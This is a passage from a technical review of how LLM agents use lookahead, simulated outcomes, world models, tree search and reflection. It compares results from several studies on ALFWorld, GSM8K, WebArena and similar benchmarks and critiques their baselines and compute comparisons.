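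Considering future steps helped GPT-3.5 judge actions in ALFWorld. Without them, its ratings of 152 partial attempts had a correlation of only 0.13 with human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.29 when the model first predicted the next steps, and to 0.52 when it received the true results from the game. In one typical mistake, the model predicted that it would open a fridge and find the apple it needed, but the fridge contained no apple. On GSM8K, adding future steps slightly lowered the correlation, from 0.42 to 0.38.

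Ma and colleagues tested agents on ALFWorld and on planning tasks defined in PDDL, with a limit of 20 steps and one worked example. "Direct action" in the table means ReAct without the written thoughts.

| Model and method | ALFWorld success (%) | PDDL success (%) | Computation relative to direct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, direct action | 19.4 | 35.0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ReAct | 18.7 | 18.3 | 11 |
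| Llama 3.1 70B, Predictive-Decoding | 44.0 | 38.3 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5, direct action | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5, ReAct | 7.5 | 3.3 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, Predictive-Decoding | 14.9 | 11.7 | 41 |

The ALFWorld gain for Llama is large, but neither baseline had a comparable amount of computation. A direct agent with fifty times the computation could have sampled many actions at each step and taken the most common one, but the experiment doesn't include such an agent.

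Another test isolates the effect of lookahead better by giving GPT-3.5 a hand-written measure of progress and changing only how far ahead it looked. GPT-3.5 completed 7.5% of ALFWorld tasks with no lookahead and 13.4% with six steps. The same change raised its success rate on the PDDL tasks from 6.7% to 8.3%. Progress in these tasks often takes several steps to show.

Longer lookahead helped more on some tasks than on others. Simulating six steps instead of one took six times as much computation and raised accuracy from 45.1% to 57.3% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but only from 77.0% to 78.5% on GSM8K.

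### Facts from earlier attempts

A simulator can't predict a hidden hole without information about it. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2026) presents LWM-Planner, which lets the agent gather that information by playing the same game repeatedly. After each attempt, the language model writes short facts, such as "(1,0) is a hole". The program replays the attempt with each new fact in the prompt and keeps the fact only if it makes the model's predictions more accurate.

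The agent then uses these facts in a search up to three actions deep, with at most four options at each point. The language model proposes the actions, predicts each result and reward, and estimates the value of the states where the search stops. An action's score is its predicted reward, minus a small step penalty, plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent takes the highest-scoring action.

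With four options at each of three steps, an agent simulates 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 actions before taking a real one. A fourth step would bring the total to 340. Storing repeated predictions and stopping at the end of a game reduce this number, but the search still takes a lot of computation.

On ALFWorld, Holt and colleagues gave the agent a fixed number of steps in each game and let it start over whenever an attempt ended. The return is roughly the number of times it finished.

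| | ReAct | ReAct with facts | Facts and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on ALFWorld | 5.00 | 8.53 | 10.42 |
| Games completed at least once (%) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 91.8 |
| Tokens used in one ALFWorld run | 35,530 | 74,419 | 827,931 |

Facts alone account for about two-thirds of the gain in return. Search adds the other third and uses eleven times as many tokens as the agent with facts. The searching agent also never completed 11 of the games, while the agent with facts never completed two and plain ReAct completed every game at least once. The searching agent finished some games far more often than the other agents did, which raised its average. For someone who needs a task done once, plain ReAct did best in this experiment, and it used the fewest tokens.

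In a small grid with hidden holes, where a wrong step ends the attempt, the agent with both facts and search scored 31.8, the agent with facts alone scored 20.2, and plain ReAct scored −265.2. ReAct had no memory between attempts and kept falling into the same holes, so the agent with facts alone is the fairer baseline. In a simplified crafting game, adding search to facts raised the score only from 149.7 to 150.3.

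In a separate run on the grid, Tree of Thoughts searched four steps deep without learned facts, used about 4,400 tokens per action and scored −61, worse than random moves at −32. LWM-Planner searched two steps deep with facts, used about 4,000 tokens and scored 8. ReAct with facts used fewer than 1,200 tokens and scored 2.3, a difference from LWM-Planner that is within the margins of error. Search did badly without the facts, but this run doesn't show whether adding search works better than using the facts alone.

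The evidence on search depth is no clearer. Searching three steps ahead gave a higher average return than searching one step ahead in three of five environments and a lower return in the other two, again with very wide margins of error. Holt and colleagues also repeated their main tests with GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than the one they first used. Agents with search did better than agents with facts alone on one ALFWorld game and worse on another, and no agent finished the third.

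### How accurate the scorer has to be

All these searches depend on scores, and examining more plans can make a scorer's mistakes more harmful because the search is more likely to find a plan that the scorer overrates. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives top marks to 5% of bad plans, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one bad plan gets top marks is 23% among five bad plans and 92% among 50.

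Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good a scorer must be for search to pay. CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, wrote database queries for two sets of questions, Spider and Bird, and short programs for GSM8K. The researchers compared three ways of using a scorer:

- Re-ranking writes five complete programs and keeps the one with the highest score.
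- Iterative correction rewrites the best program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds programs one line or clause at a time, completes each partial program by simulation, and continues from the best-scored part.

They then simulated scorers of different accuracy by taking the correct score and reversing it at random in a set share of cases. Tree search did worse than the other methods when the scorer was right at most 80% of the time. Its results rose sharply at 90%, where it began to overtake them.

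This is the source of the often-repeated rule that tree search needs a scorer with at least 90% accuracy. The figure is approximate because it comes from one implementation tested at a few widely spaced settings. Even with a perfect scorer, tree search was significantly better than re-ranking only on Spider (76.2% against 71.0%). Its gains on Bird (29.3% against 27.0%) and GSM8K (73.0% against 64.1%) were not significant, and the slow search ran on only 100 GSM8K problems.

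The paper also uses accuracy in two senses. For real scorers, it is the share of pairs in which the correct program scores higher than the wrong one. A simulated scorer set to 90% on the math problems would rank such a pair correctly 81% of the time, tie 18% of the time and reverse the order 1% of the time, so it is not equivalent to a real scorer with 90% accuracy. Real errors are also less random than simulated ones.

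GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest scorer tested, ranked about 76% of pairs correctly on both the Spider and Bird database questions and 94% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 reached 90.0% on Spider and 89.2% on Bird when given each query's results. In full runs with this improved scorer, tree search still gained almost nothing over re-ranking, scoring 66.0% against 67.0% on Spider and 22.7% against 22.3% on Bird. It also took roughly 15 to 20 times as long on Bird.

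Chen, White and colleagues also examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the scorer had preferred a wrong program. Once a wrong partial program received a high score, the search tended to continue from it and rarely explored the others. In the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct program.

Checking whether queries run improved the scorers considerably. In half of the 50 scoring mistakes that the researchers inspected on Bird, CodeLlama had preferred a query that couldn't run. Giving such queries a score of zero raised its accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 78.8%. A coding agent can often do this, but an agent choosing a holiday has no comparable check.

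The threshold may not carry over to current models. The generator and the scorers date from 2024 or earlier, and a better generator leaves fewer errors for search to correct. In an August 2026 review, Wei and colleagues still cite the 2024 study when they warn that more search can lower accuracy if scores correlate only weakly with success. They recommend search for tasks whose final answers can be checked reliably, such as mathematics or code with tests, and simpler methods such as re-ranking where scores are unreliable. More recent evidence on stronger scorers is indirect, and the clearest comes from Ma and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K.

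### Comparisons at a similar cost

Ma and colleagues gave several methods the same scorer, Math-Shepherd, a model trained to rate steps in mathematical reasoning. Llama 3 8B wrote the answers. The amounts of computation reported below include what the scorer used.

| Method | Computation (trillion operations) | Correct on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no scorer | 5.6 | 70.4 |
| Best-scored of about eight answers | 44.9 | 85.9 |
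| Tree of Thoughts | 88.2 | 82.0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 376.2 | 85.5 |
| Predictive-Decoding, smaller budget | 185.2 | 87.9 |
| Predictive-Decoding, larger budget | 366.1 | 89.9 |

Picking the best of about eight finished answers beat Tree of Thoughts with half the compute and matched Monte Carlo tree search with an eighth of the compute. This agrees with the 2024 result, but Ma and colleagues don't report how accurately Math-Shepherd ranks answers, so the comparison can't test the 90% figure.

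Predictive-Decoding answered 4.4 percentage points more problems correctly than Monte Carlo tree search on nearly the same budget. It also beat the best of eight answers by 4.0 points, but used eight times the computation. Generating more answers would probably not have closed that gap, because the benefit of ranking extra answers leveled off in a smaller test of 189 problems. A good scorer can therefore make lookahead worthwhile, but how a program uses the lookahead also matters.

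Without the trained scorer, the advantage was less consistent. Sampling eight answers to each GSM8K problem and taking the most common one gave 80.9%. Predictive-Decoding scored 78.5% and used 2.7 times as much computation. On MATH, Predictive-Decoding did better, scoring 34.0% compared with 31.8% for the vote.

Computation is difficult to compare across papers. Wei and colleagues propose that researchers separately report the computation used to generate text, to score it and to check it, as well as the total time. They roughly estimate a model's computation as twice its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. Ma and colleagues multiply by six instead of two, so their totals would be three times as large for the same work, though the ratios within their tables are unaffected. They also count only the tokens a model writes, although an agent that rereads a long history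 before every action may use more computation for reading than for writing.

Wei and colleagues report that studies of tree search in mathematics and programming often find gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding. A single greedily decoded answer uses about the least compute of any baseline, so these figures combine the benefit of searching with the benefit of using more compute.

### How often to plan

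WebDreamer, Predictive-Decoding and LWM-Planner all replan before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent should plan that often, using written plans instead of a search. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions wrote a plan at fixed intervals, kept it in context, and followed it until the next one. Others planned at every step or never. The agents had to find their way through a graph whose links they discovered as they moved, and to survive in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft.

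In both tasks, over 100 runs each, planning at a moderate interval worked better than planning at every step or never planning. The best interval differed between tasks. Paglieri and colleagues found the same general pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in TextWorld, a text-based game.

They explain it by weighing the benefits of planning against its drawbacks. A new plan is worth making if its expected reward exceeds the old plan's by more than a penalty for planning. The penalty covers tokens, waiting time and instability, meaning that the agent keeps abandoning half-finished plans for new ones that are no better. In their formula, the instability penalty rises with the frequency of planning and falls with the quality of the plans, so an agent with perfect plans could replan constantly without incurring it.

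Paglieri and colleagues didn't measure this drawback directly. Their best evidence is that the agent that planned at every step in the graph also returned most often to places it had already visited. They mention other possible causes, such as excessive reasoning and a longer context that distracts the model. The experiment also doesn't show that searching before every action is harmful. A written plan doesn't have to compare alternatives or predict their results. FLARE does both, replans at every step, and did well.

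When told to plan only when necessary, the model usually planned at every step or not at all. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 recorded games in which a larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for long plans. The resulting agent did better than one trained on the same actions with the plans removed. Without the recorded examples, reinforcement learning with planning gave worse results than reinforcement learning without it. The trained agent slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 against 0.379), which had not been trained on the game, and wrote 85% fewer tokens.

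A higher penalty made the agent plan less without hurting its play much. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that training had moved some of the planning into the model's weights, which could also explain why the trained policy matched FLARE on ALFWorld. The agent still benefited from plans written by people. With them, it collected diamonds, the last goal in Crafter, which none of the agents had done alone.

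## Tests of what a simulated outcome adds to a decision

When WebDreamer simulates an action, its scorer receives both a prediction and more text about that action. Either could explain why WebDreamer beats a reactive agent, and removing the simulation can't show which one does because it removes both. Chen and Chen kept the planner the same and changed only the text.

### Swapping the notes

Their planner works like WebDreamer, but in ALFWorld. For each candidate action, the language model writes a note predicting the result, then reads the note and rates the action from 1 to 9.

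Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision offers four actions. One comes from a planning program, two are other possible actions, and the fourth is impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent has already left. A choice is correct if no other option leads to the goal in fewer steps. Random guessing would be correct about 26% of the time.

| Note on each action | Llama 3.1 8B, correct (%) | Qwen3.8 27B, correct (%) | Gemma 4 31B, correct (%) |
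|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Purpose of the action, with no outcome | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Own simulations, shuffled among the actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True next observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| True observations, shuffled among the actions | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
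| True observation with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

True observations raised accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 points. The models' own simulations changed it by −1.2 to +0.1 points, no more than the filler did. Shuffled or false notes made the scorers' choices much worse, which shows that the scorers were using the notes.

In a second version, however, where the scorer saw all four actions side by side and named the best, filler did raise accuracy. Gemma was right 63.6% of the time without notes, 70.3% with filler and 79.2% with statements of purpose. When an experiment compares options side by side, some of the apparent gain from lookahead may therefore come from the extra text alone.

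### The garbage can

In one game, Llama had to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It was at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD, so the best action was to pick it up. Without notes, Llama rated that action 7.34 and rated "go to garbagecan 1" 6.82, although the second move was useless because it was already there.

The game returns "Nothing happens" for the useless move, but Llama's simulation described arriving at the garbage can and finding the CD. Llama's rating of the move rose to 7.47, overtaking the right action. When Llama was given the true observation, the rating fell to 5.04.

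Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions, including every move to the place where the agent already stood. Across all three models, correct choices tended to accompany correct predictions of whether an action would work, but had little connection to correct predictions of which objects would appear.

Qwen and Gemma predicted success for only about a quarter of the impossible actions, but predicting failure could do little to improve their decisions. Even without notes, they chose an impossible action in only 3.7% and 2.6% of decisions, respectively, so avoiding all of them could raise accuracy by at most that many points. Their simulations were also most likely to predict failure for an impossible action when the scorer already ranked it last. When Chen and Chen used the game to correct the predictions of whether each action succeeded, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama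 and by 2.1 and 2.3 points for the larger models.

Asking the models to check an action's preconditions first was less effective. It cut the share of impossible actions that the models simulated as successful to 32% for Llama, 11% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. But Llama also predicted failure for a quarter of the possible actions, and only Qwen's choices improved, by 1.3 points.

### What a true observation gives away

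The true observation is an unfairly high standard for a simulator because it can include the contents of a drawer the agent has never opened. Chen and Chen therefore tested a version that showed whether and how the action worked but hid any newly visible objects. This version raised accuracy by 7.2 points for Llama, 2.6 for Qwen and 2.5 for Gemma. So for the two larger models, about 70% of the benefit of true observations came from facts that no simulator could have predicted.

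The difference between true observations and the models' own simulations is clearest in the 572 decisions where the best action was to visit or open somewhere new. In these decisions, true observations raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while simulations changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points. Sensible guesses about an object's location can be graded as errors here, even though they can help over a whole game.

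### Whole games

Chen and Chen then had Qwen and Gemma play 134 new games of up to 40 steps. At each step, the model proposed eight actions, the program kept the four distinct actions proposed most often, and the model rated them with one type of note. Chen and Chen also added a type without predictions, the recalled observation, which repeated what the agent had last seen at the place an action led to or recorded that the agent had not been there.

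| How the agent chose | Qwen, games won (%) | Gemma, games won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Took its most likely action, without ratings | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Ratings without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Ratings with the purpose of each action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Ratings with recalled observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Ratings with its own simulations | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Ratings with its own simulations, shuffled | 76.1 | not tested |
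| Ratings with true next observations | 88.8 | 77.6 |

The simulations had not helped in single decisions, but now they raised Qwen's success rate by 9.0 points over ratings without notes (95% interval 3.7 to 14.2). They did as well as true observations, even though most of the objects Qwen imagined were not there.

In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched all the shelves again and lost. With simulations, it imagined a watch on the armchair and another on the dresser. It found nothing on the armchair, and it never went to the dresser, which did hold a watch. Instead it searched other likely places until it found a watch in a drawer, and it finished in 16 steps.

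Gemma's result is less encouraging because lookahead only made up for a poor rating step. Gemma won 77.6% of games by taking its most likely action, and fewer when it used ratings without notes. Adding simulations to the ratings raised its win rate by 6.0 points, to 76.9%. Using true observations instead raised it only to 77.6%.

### Are simulations only reminders?

Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation mostly restates information the agent already has. In a single decision, the scorer already uses that information, so repeating it doesn't help. In a long game, a command such as "go to shelf 3" doesn't show that shelf 3 was empty, so the scorer would have to find that fact in the history unless a note next to the command includes it.

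The recalled observations support this explanation, since they gave Qwen 6.0 of the 9.0 points even though they contain no predictions. When Qwen used its own simulations, returns to places it had already visited also fell from 39% to 32% of its moves between places. The notes had to be about the right action, since shuffling them lowered performance by 14.2 points.

The simulations did more than restate past observations, however. When Qwen followed a simulation that placed the target somewhere new, the target was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without notes. A guess that a watch will be on a dresser is a prediction, even if it comes from general knowledge and is usually wrong, and the recalled observations contain no such guesses.

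It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from reminders. Qwen won only four more games with simulations than with recalled observations, and Chen and Chen ran each method once. The prompts also include at most the last ten steps of the game, so an observation recalled from before then would give the scorer information it could no longer see, rather than restate what was already in the prompt. Showing the scorer the whole history would test this directly, and might produce part of the gain without any notes.

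The study covers one text game with predictable rules, one-step lookahead, and three open models. Only two models played whole games, because Llama won just 9 of 274 in a pilot. WebDreamer's gain on real websites may also come partly from reminders, but nobody has run the same controls there.

### An exact simulator as an optional tool

In Chen and Chen's experiment, a program supplied a true observation for every candidate. An agent that has to decide for itself when to simulate can make poor use of an equally good simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that read images and text try out actions in an exact copy of the environment. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, finding a target in a 3D room, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban box-pushing puzzles.

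| Model | No simulator, success (%) | Optional simulator, success (%) | Required simulator, success (%) | Attempts that used the optional simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 20.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 99.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 6.6 |
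| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22.1 |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved when given the optional simulator, by no more than two points, and six models got worse. Some rarely used the tool, but heavy use didn't help either. Maverick used it heavily and dropped eight points. The paper also reports that some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, but that was in separate tests on questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator.

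Qian and colleagues compared attempts with and without the simulator, using GPT-4o to label what had gone wrong. Common problems were repeating actions, planning repeatedly without making progress, and misreading the simulated result. They conclude that the models are poor at deciding what to simulate and when to act on the result. The prompts may have encouraged some of these problems, since they described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative" although it was an exact copy of the environment.

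A simpler explanation for part of the harm is the limit of 15 turns per attempt, because the paper's algorithm counts each simulation as a turn. When Qian and colleagues required GPT-4o mini to simulate before acting, it ran about 12 simulations in an average attempt of 14 turns, leaving about two turns for real actions. Its drop to 4% is therefore unsurprising. With the optional simulator, Maverick averaged 4.8 simulations per attempt and GPT-5 only 0.4, which may help explain why GPT-5 avoided a loss. But GPT-4o also averaged fewer than one simulation per attempt and still lost four points, so the turn limit can't be the only cause.

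The paper's counts of attempts that the simulator "helped" or "hurt" are unreliable. In the 3D room task, Qwen2.5-VL 72B used the simulator in only 0.3% of attempts. Yet 15.3% of its attempts changed from failure to success when the simulator was available, and 15.7% from success to failure. Nearly all those changes must have come from the different prompt or from chance. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

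### More accurate predictions, similar results

A language model asked to imagine an outcome is usually much less accurate than an exact copy of the environment. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on predicting how actions change the state of text games and found it unreliable. But *From Word to World* (2025) reports that models trained on a game's transitions can track its state over long stretches if the training covers enough kinds of behavior and the game isn't too complex.

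Memory can also make predictions more accurate without retraining. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, built a system called WorldEvolver that stores what happened after each action and retrieves the results of the five most similar actions. When a prediction turns out to be wrong, the model writes a rule to avoid the mistake. A filter then hides any prediction the model isn't almost certain about. For each prediction, the program computes

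q = exp(average log probability of its tokens),

and shows the prediction to the agent only if q is above a threshold, typically 0.9999 or higher for Gemma.

Zhang and colleagues measured both prediction and task success in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in five attempts. These are the results for a ReAct agent running on Gemma 4 26B.

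| World model | ALFWorld, exact predictions (%) | ALFWorld, tasks solved (%) | ScienceWorld, exact predictions (%) | ScienceWorld, tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.9 | – | 44.4 |
| Retrieval from a fixed library | 20.1 | 22.4 | 14.9 | 43.3 |
| WorldEvolver without the filter | 52.9 | 24.6 | 51.6 | 46.7 |
| WorldEvolver with the filter | 52.9 | 26.1 | 51.6 | 52.2 |

Without memory, the same model exactly predicted 3.6% of observations in ALFWorld and 0.4% in ScienceWorld. Retrieval from a fixed library greatly improved prediction, but the agent solved slightly fewer tasks than with no world model. The full system solved three more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and seven more of the 90 ScienceWorld tasks than the agent without predictions, but the confidence intervals overlap. With GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model, filtered predictions helped in two of four comparisons and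 hurt in the other two.

The effect was small partly because the predictions seldom changed what the agent did. When Gemma was given a filtered prediction, it changed its intended action in only 5% to 17% of steps. Another reason is that an agent can often recover from a wrong action once it receives the real result.

How closely a predicted state matches the wording of the real one is also a poor guide to its usefulness. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) notes that an agent might not make the same decision in both states, even when the prediction scores high on text matching.

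### Which errors change the plan

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows how uninformative total error can be. The study used a search program, with no language model, in a small grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six variables, such as the positions of the agent and key, affect the best action, while another six, such as the position of a distracting object, do not.

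Their measure of decision-relevant error is

(1/H) Σ wⱼ (predicted value − true value)²,

summed over H predicted steps and over all the variables. The weight wⱼ reflects how much variable j affects the value of a state, and is zero for irrelevant variables. Total error gives every variable the same weight.

Two simulated world models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the first, whose added errors were only in irrelevant variables, and 37% of the time with the second, which had most of its added errors in relevant ones. The design nearly guarantees this difference, because the planner never uses the irrelevant variables. Which variables matter also depends on the task. When a color determined which of two goals was safe, the agent's success rate with a model that mispredicted the color fell from 97% to 82%.

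The world models the researchers trained from data are more informative, because even the new measure ranked them badly. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error led to success only 4% of the time. Another model was trained mostly on random behavior, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. It never learned that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up, so every simulated route through the door appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. The model's average errors were still small, because the event it got wrong was rare, even though the whole plan depended on it.

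Similarly, in ALFWorld, a simulator can describe the kitchen accurately but fail to predict that the agent can't take a mug from a counter after moving away from it.

### Training a world model for the web

For web agents, the detail that matters to a decision may be a single changed field on a long page. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained a world model to describe what an action changes instead of reproducing the whole page. An agent using this model outperformed a tree-search agent at lower cost and in less time. According to Chen and Chen's summary, the same work found that language models chose much better when they saw true outcomes, and that prompting a model to simulate outcomes without training it to do so could produce worse results than not simulating at all.

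*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (Li, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model to tell outcomes apart. The model reads a page and an action, then writes a description of the result. A second language model receives this description and two real pages, one produced by that action and one by a different action on the same starting page. The world model earns a reward if the second model picks the page that the first action produced. The description can omit anything that would be the same after either action.

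On new examples, the trained model's descriptions identified the right page 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for WebDreamer's own trained world model. GPT-4o scored 49.4%, and a model trained on the same data as the first to reproduce the full page structure scored 47.8%, both no better than chance. The first model kept its advantage over two existing web world models when other language models did the judging.

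Li and colleagues then tested agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks. GPT-4o completed 13.9% when it chose one action directly, 21.8% when it proposed five and ranked them, and 28.5% when the ranking also included the trained model's predictions. More than half of the gain therefore came from proposing and ranking actions without simulation. With the predictions, GPT-4o completed 11 more tasks. This test had no control with shuffled predictions or with predictions from GPT-4o itself, so it doesn't show how much the accuracy of the trained model's predictions mattered.

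The trained model's training data also came from the same family of websites as the test. It is therefore a good example of a simulator with information the scorer lacks, but the test doesn't show how well it would work on unfamiliar sites.

### Learning to predict, or just more training

Some methods use prediction to train the agent. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether the content of those predictions matters. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predicting the next observation in ALFWorld. In one control, the model had to match an observation from a different moment in the training data, and in another, a coin flip decided the reward.

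| Training reward | Correct predictions (%) | Success in one attempt (%) | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) | Actions that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 63.3 |
| Match the true next observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 19.4 |
| Match an unrelated observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.3 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 19.5 |

Training on unrelated observations made predictions much worse but kept almost 90% of the improvement in single attempts. Training with random rewards kept nearly three-quarters of it. When the prompt no longer listed the available actions, the model trained on true observations succeeded less often (9.0%) than the models trained on unrelated observations (14.5%) or coin flips (14.3%).

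Che and colleagues found that all the trained models considered more alternatives and got stuck in loops less often. But much of the gain may come from fewer failed actions. The untrained model failed to carry out 63% of its actions, partly because it wrote them in the wrong form, and every kind of training reduced such failures sharply. A model that started with fewer failures might gain less from random rewards. All the tested models belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

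True observations still gave the best single-attempt success when the prompt listed the actions, so learning to predict may be useful. Che and colleagues also cite an experiment with Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training. But an improvement after training on predictions is weak evidence that better prediction caused it.

### When foresight is useful

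Foresight helps when it gives the scorer a fact it lacks or has failed to use, and that fact changes which action ranks first. A more capable model can supply such facts as a simulator, but it is sometimes better used to choose the action itself. With Qwen's simulations, Llama's accuracy at single decisions rose by 5.0 points to 72.6%, but Qwen alone reached 85.3% without simulating anything. A separate world model makes more sense when it is small but has learned the particular environment, as in the web experiment.

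Designers can find out how much a better simulator could help before they build one. Chen and Chen recommend comparing an agent's own simulations with true outcomes and with placebo notes. The true outcomes should leave out anything the agent could not have known. If the true outcomes barely improve the agent's choices, as with Qwen and Gemma at single decisions, better prediction of the next step would help little. Recalled observations are worth trying first because they require no extra text from the model.

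Sometimes an agent can get the missing fact only from the environment. If it doesn't know what is in a drawer, it can usually open the drawer in a step or two and find out for certain. Simulation is most valuable when an action can't be undone, but most of these experiments took place in games and test websites where a wrong move does little harm.

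## Whether reflection corrects short-sighted choices

Besides simulating outcomes, an agent can reflect on its choices after a failed attempt, while revising a draft, or just before each action. Whether reflection corrects short-sighted choices depends mostly on how much the agent has learned by the time it reflects.

### Retrying after a failure

*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) describes an agent that attempts the same task repeatedly. After each attempt, an evaluator judges whether it succeeded. If it failed, a language model reads the transcript and the verdict, then writes a short lesson. Ideally, the lesson identifies the action that caused later ones to fail and suggests an alternative. The program adds the lesson to the prompt, resets the environment and starts again.

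The agent gains two kinds of new information, the observations from the failed attempt and the evaluation of it. ALFWorld, the household game, signals only success, so the program counted an attempt as failed and ended it if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action and getting the same response.

Within 12 attempts, the agent solved 130 of 134 games, 22 percentage points more than a ReAct agent that restarted without writing lessons. But the ReAct agent also kept no record of earlier attempts, so it could search the same empty cabinets again. A test on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, better separates the effect of writing lessons from that of remembering earlier attempts. Showing the agent its last transcript helped, and adding written reflection raised the score by another 8 points. However, after each attempt the agent received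 feedback on whether its answer matched the correct one.

Shinn and colleagues describe two ways lessons help in ALFWorld. The agent can identify an early mistake in a long attempt, or it can search many places thoroughly over several attempts. Only the first corrects a choice with delayed consequences, and the paper doesn't report how many games each accounts for. In the FLARE experiments, Reflexion led ReAct by just 2.9 points on ALFWorld.

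### Criticizing a draft

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, give specific feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback, for up to four rounds. No outside information enters this loop, so any improvement has to come from knowledge the model failed to use in its draft, or from instructions in the feedback prompt that the first prompt lacked.

The method worked well when flaws were easy to see in the finished text. GPT-4's score for writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%, but on grade-school math, none of three models gained more than 0.2 points. For 94% of the math problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points.

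Neglecting a consequence is probably more like making a math error than leaving out a word, because the plan can still read well.

### Preparing alternatives before acting

In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a method they call anticipatory reflection. A GPT-4 agent splits a web task into subtasks and proposes an action. The program then asks for alternatives with the prompt "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:". The program stores these alternatives with the current page, and the agent carries out its original choice.

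Next, the model judges whether the resulting page fits the subtask. If it doesn't, the agent returns to a stored page and tries an alternative. When no alternatives remain, it writes a new plan.

Despite the method's name, the prompt contains no question about how the action might fail or what would follow it. The agent gets new information only after it acts, and can use that information only if it can go back. In one example, the agent has to find the color of a picture frame bought in a certain month. It opens an order, finds no frame, returns to the list and opens another. The first choice was reasonable given what the agent knew, and it did no harm.

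On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, anticipatory reflection completed 23.5% after seven rounds. A version of LATS, the tree search over real actions, completed 22.7%, only six or seven fewer tasks, and an agent that revised its plan only after failing completed 19.8%. Anticipatory reflection and tree search can both return to earlier pages, which may explain most of their advantage over the third agent. Preparing alternatives did reduce the number of new plans per task, from 1.16 with tree search to 0.64.

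### What a second look can change

In the two-door example, a short-sighted agent takes door A and gets 3 points, without observing that B would have given 11. If the task restarts, the agent's reflection can suggest B only as a guess, which another attempt would test. If the task doesn't restart, reflection comes too late to change the choice. And if the evaluator counts 3 points as a success, nothing prompts the agent to reflect or shows that it could have scored 8 more.

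An agent that reflects before choosing still relies on the judgment that ranked A first. Criticism can help if it leads the model to use a fact it had overlooked, such as a prize mentioned in the task description. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a model's own feedback can't supply a fact the model never had. Chen and Chen found that simulated outcomes also mostly restated what the agent already knew.

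Reflection can also replace a good choice with a bad one. Suppose the first choice is right with probability p, and reflection corrects a share f of wrong choices but spoils a share b of right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)f − pb.

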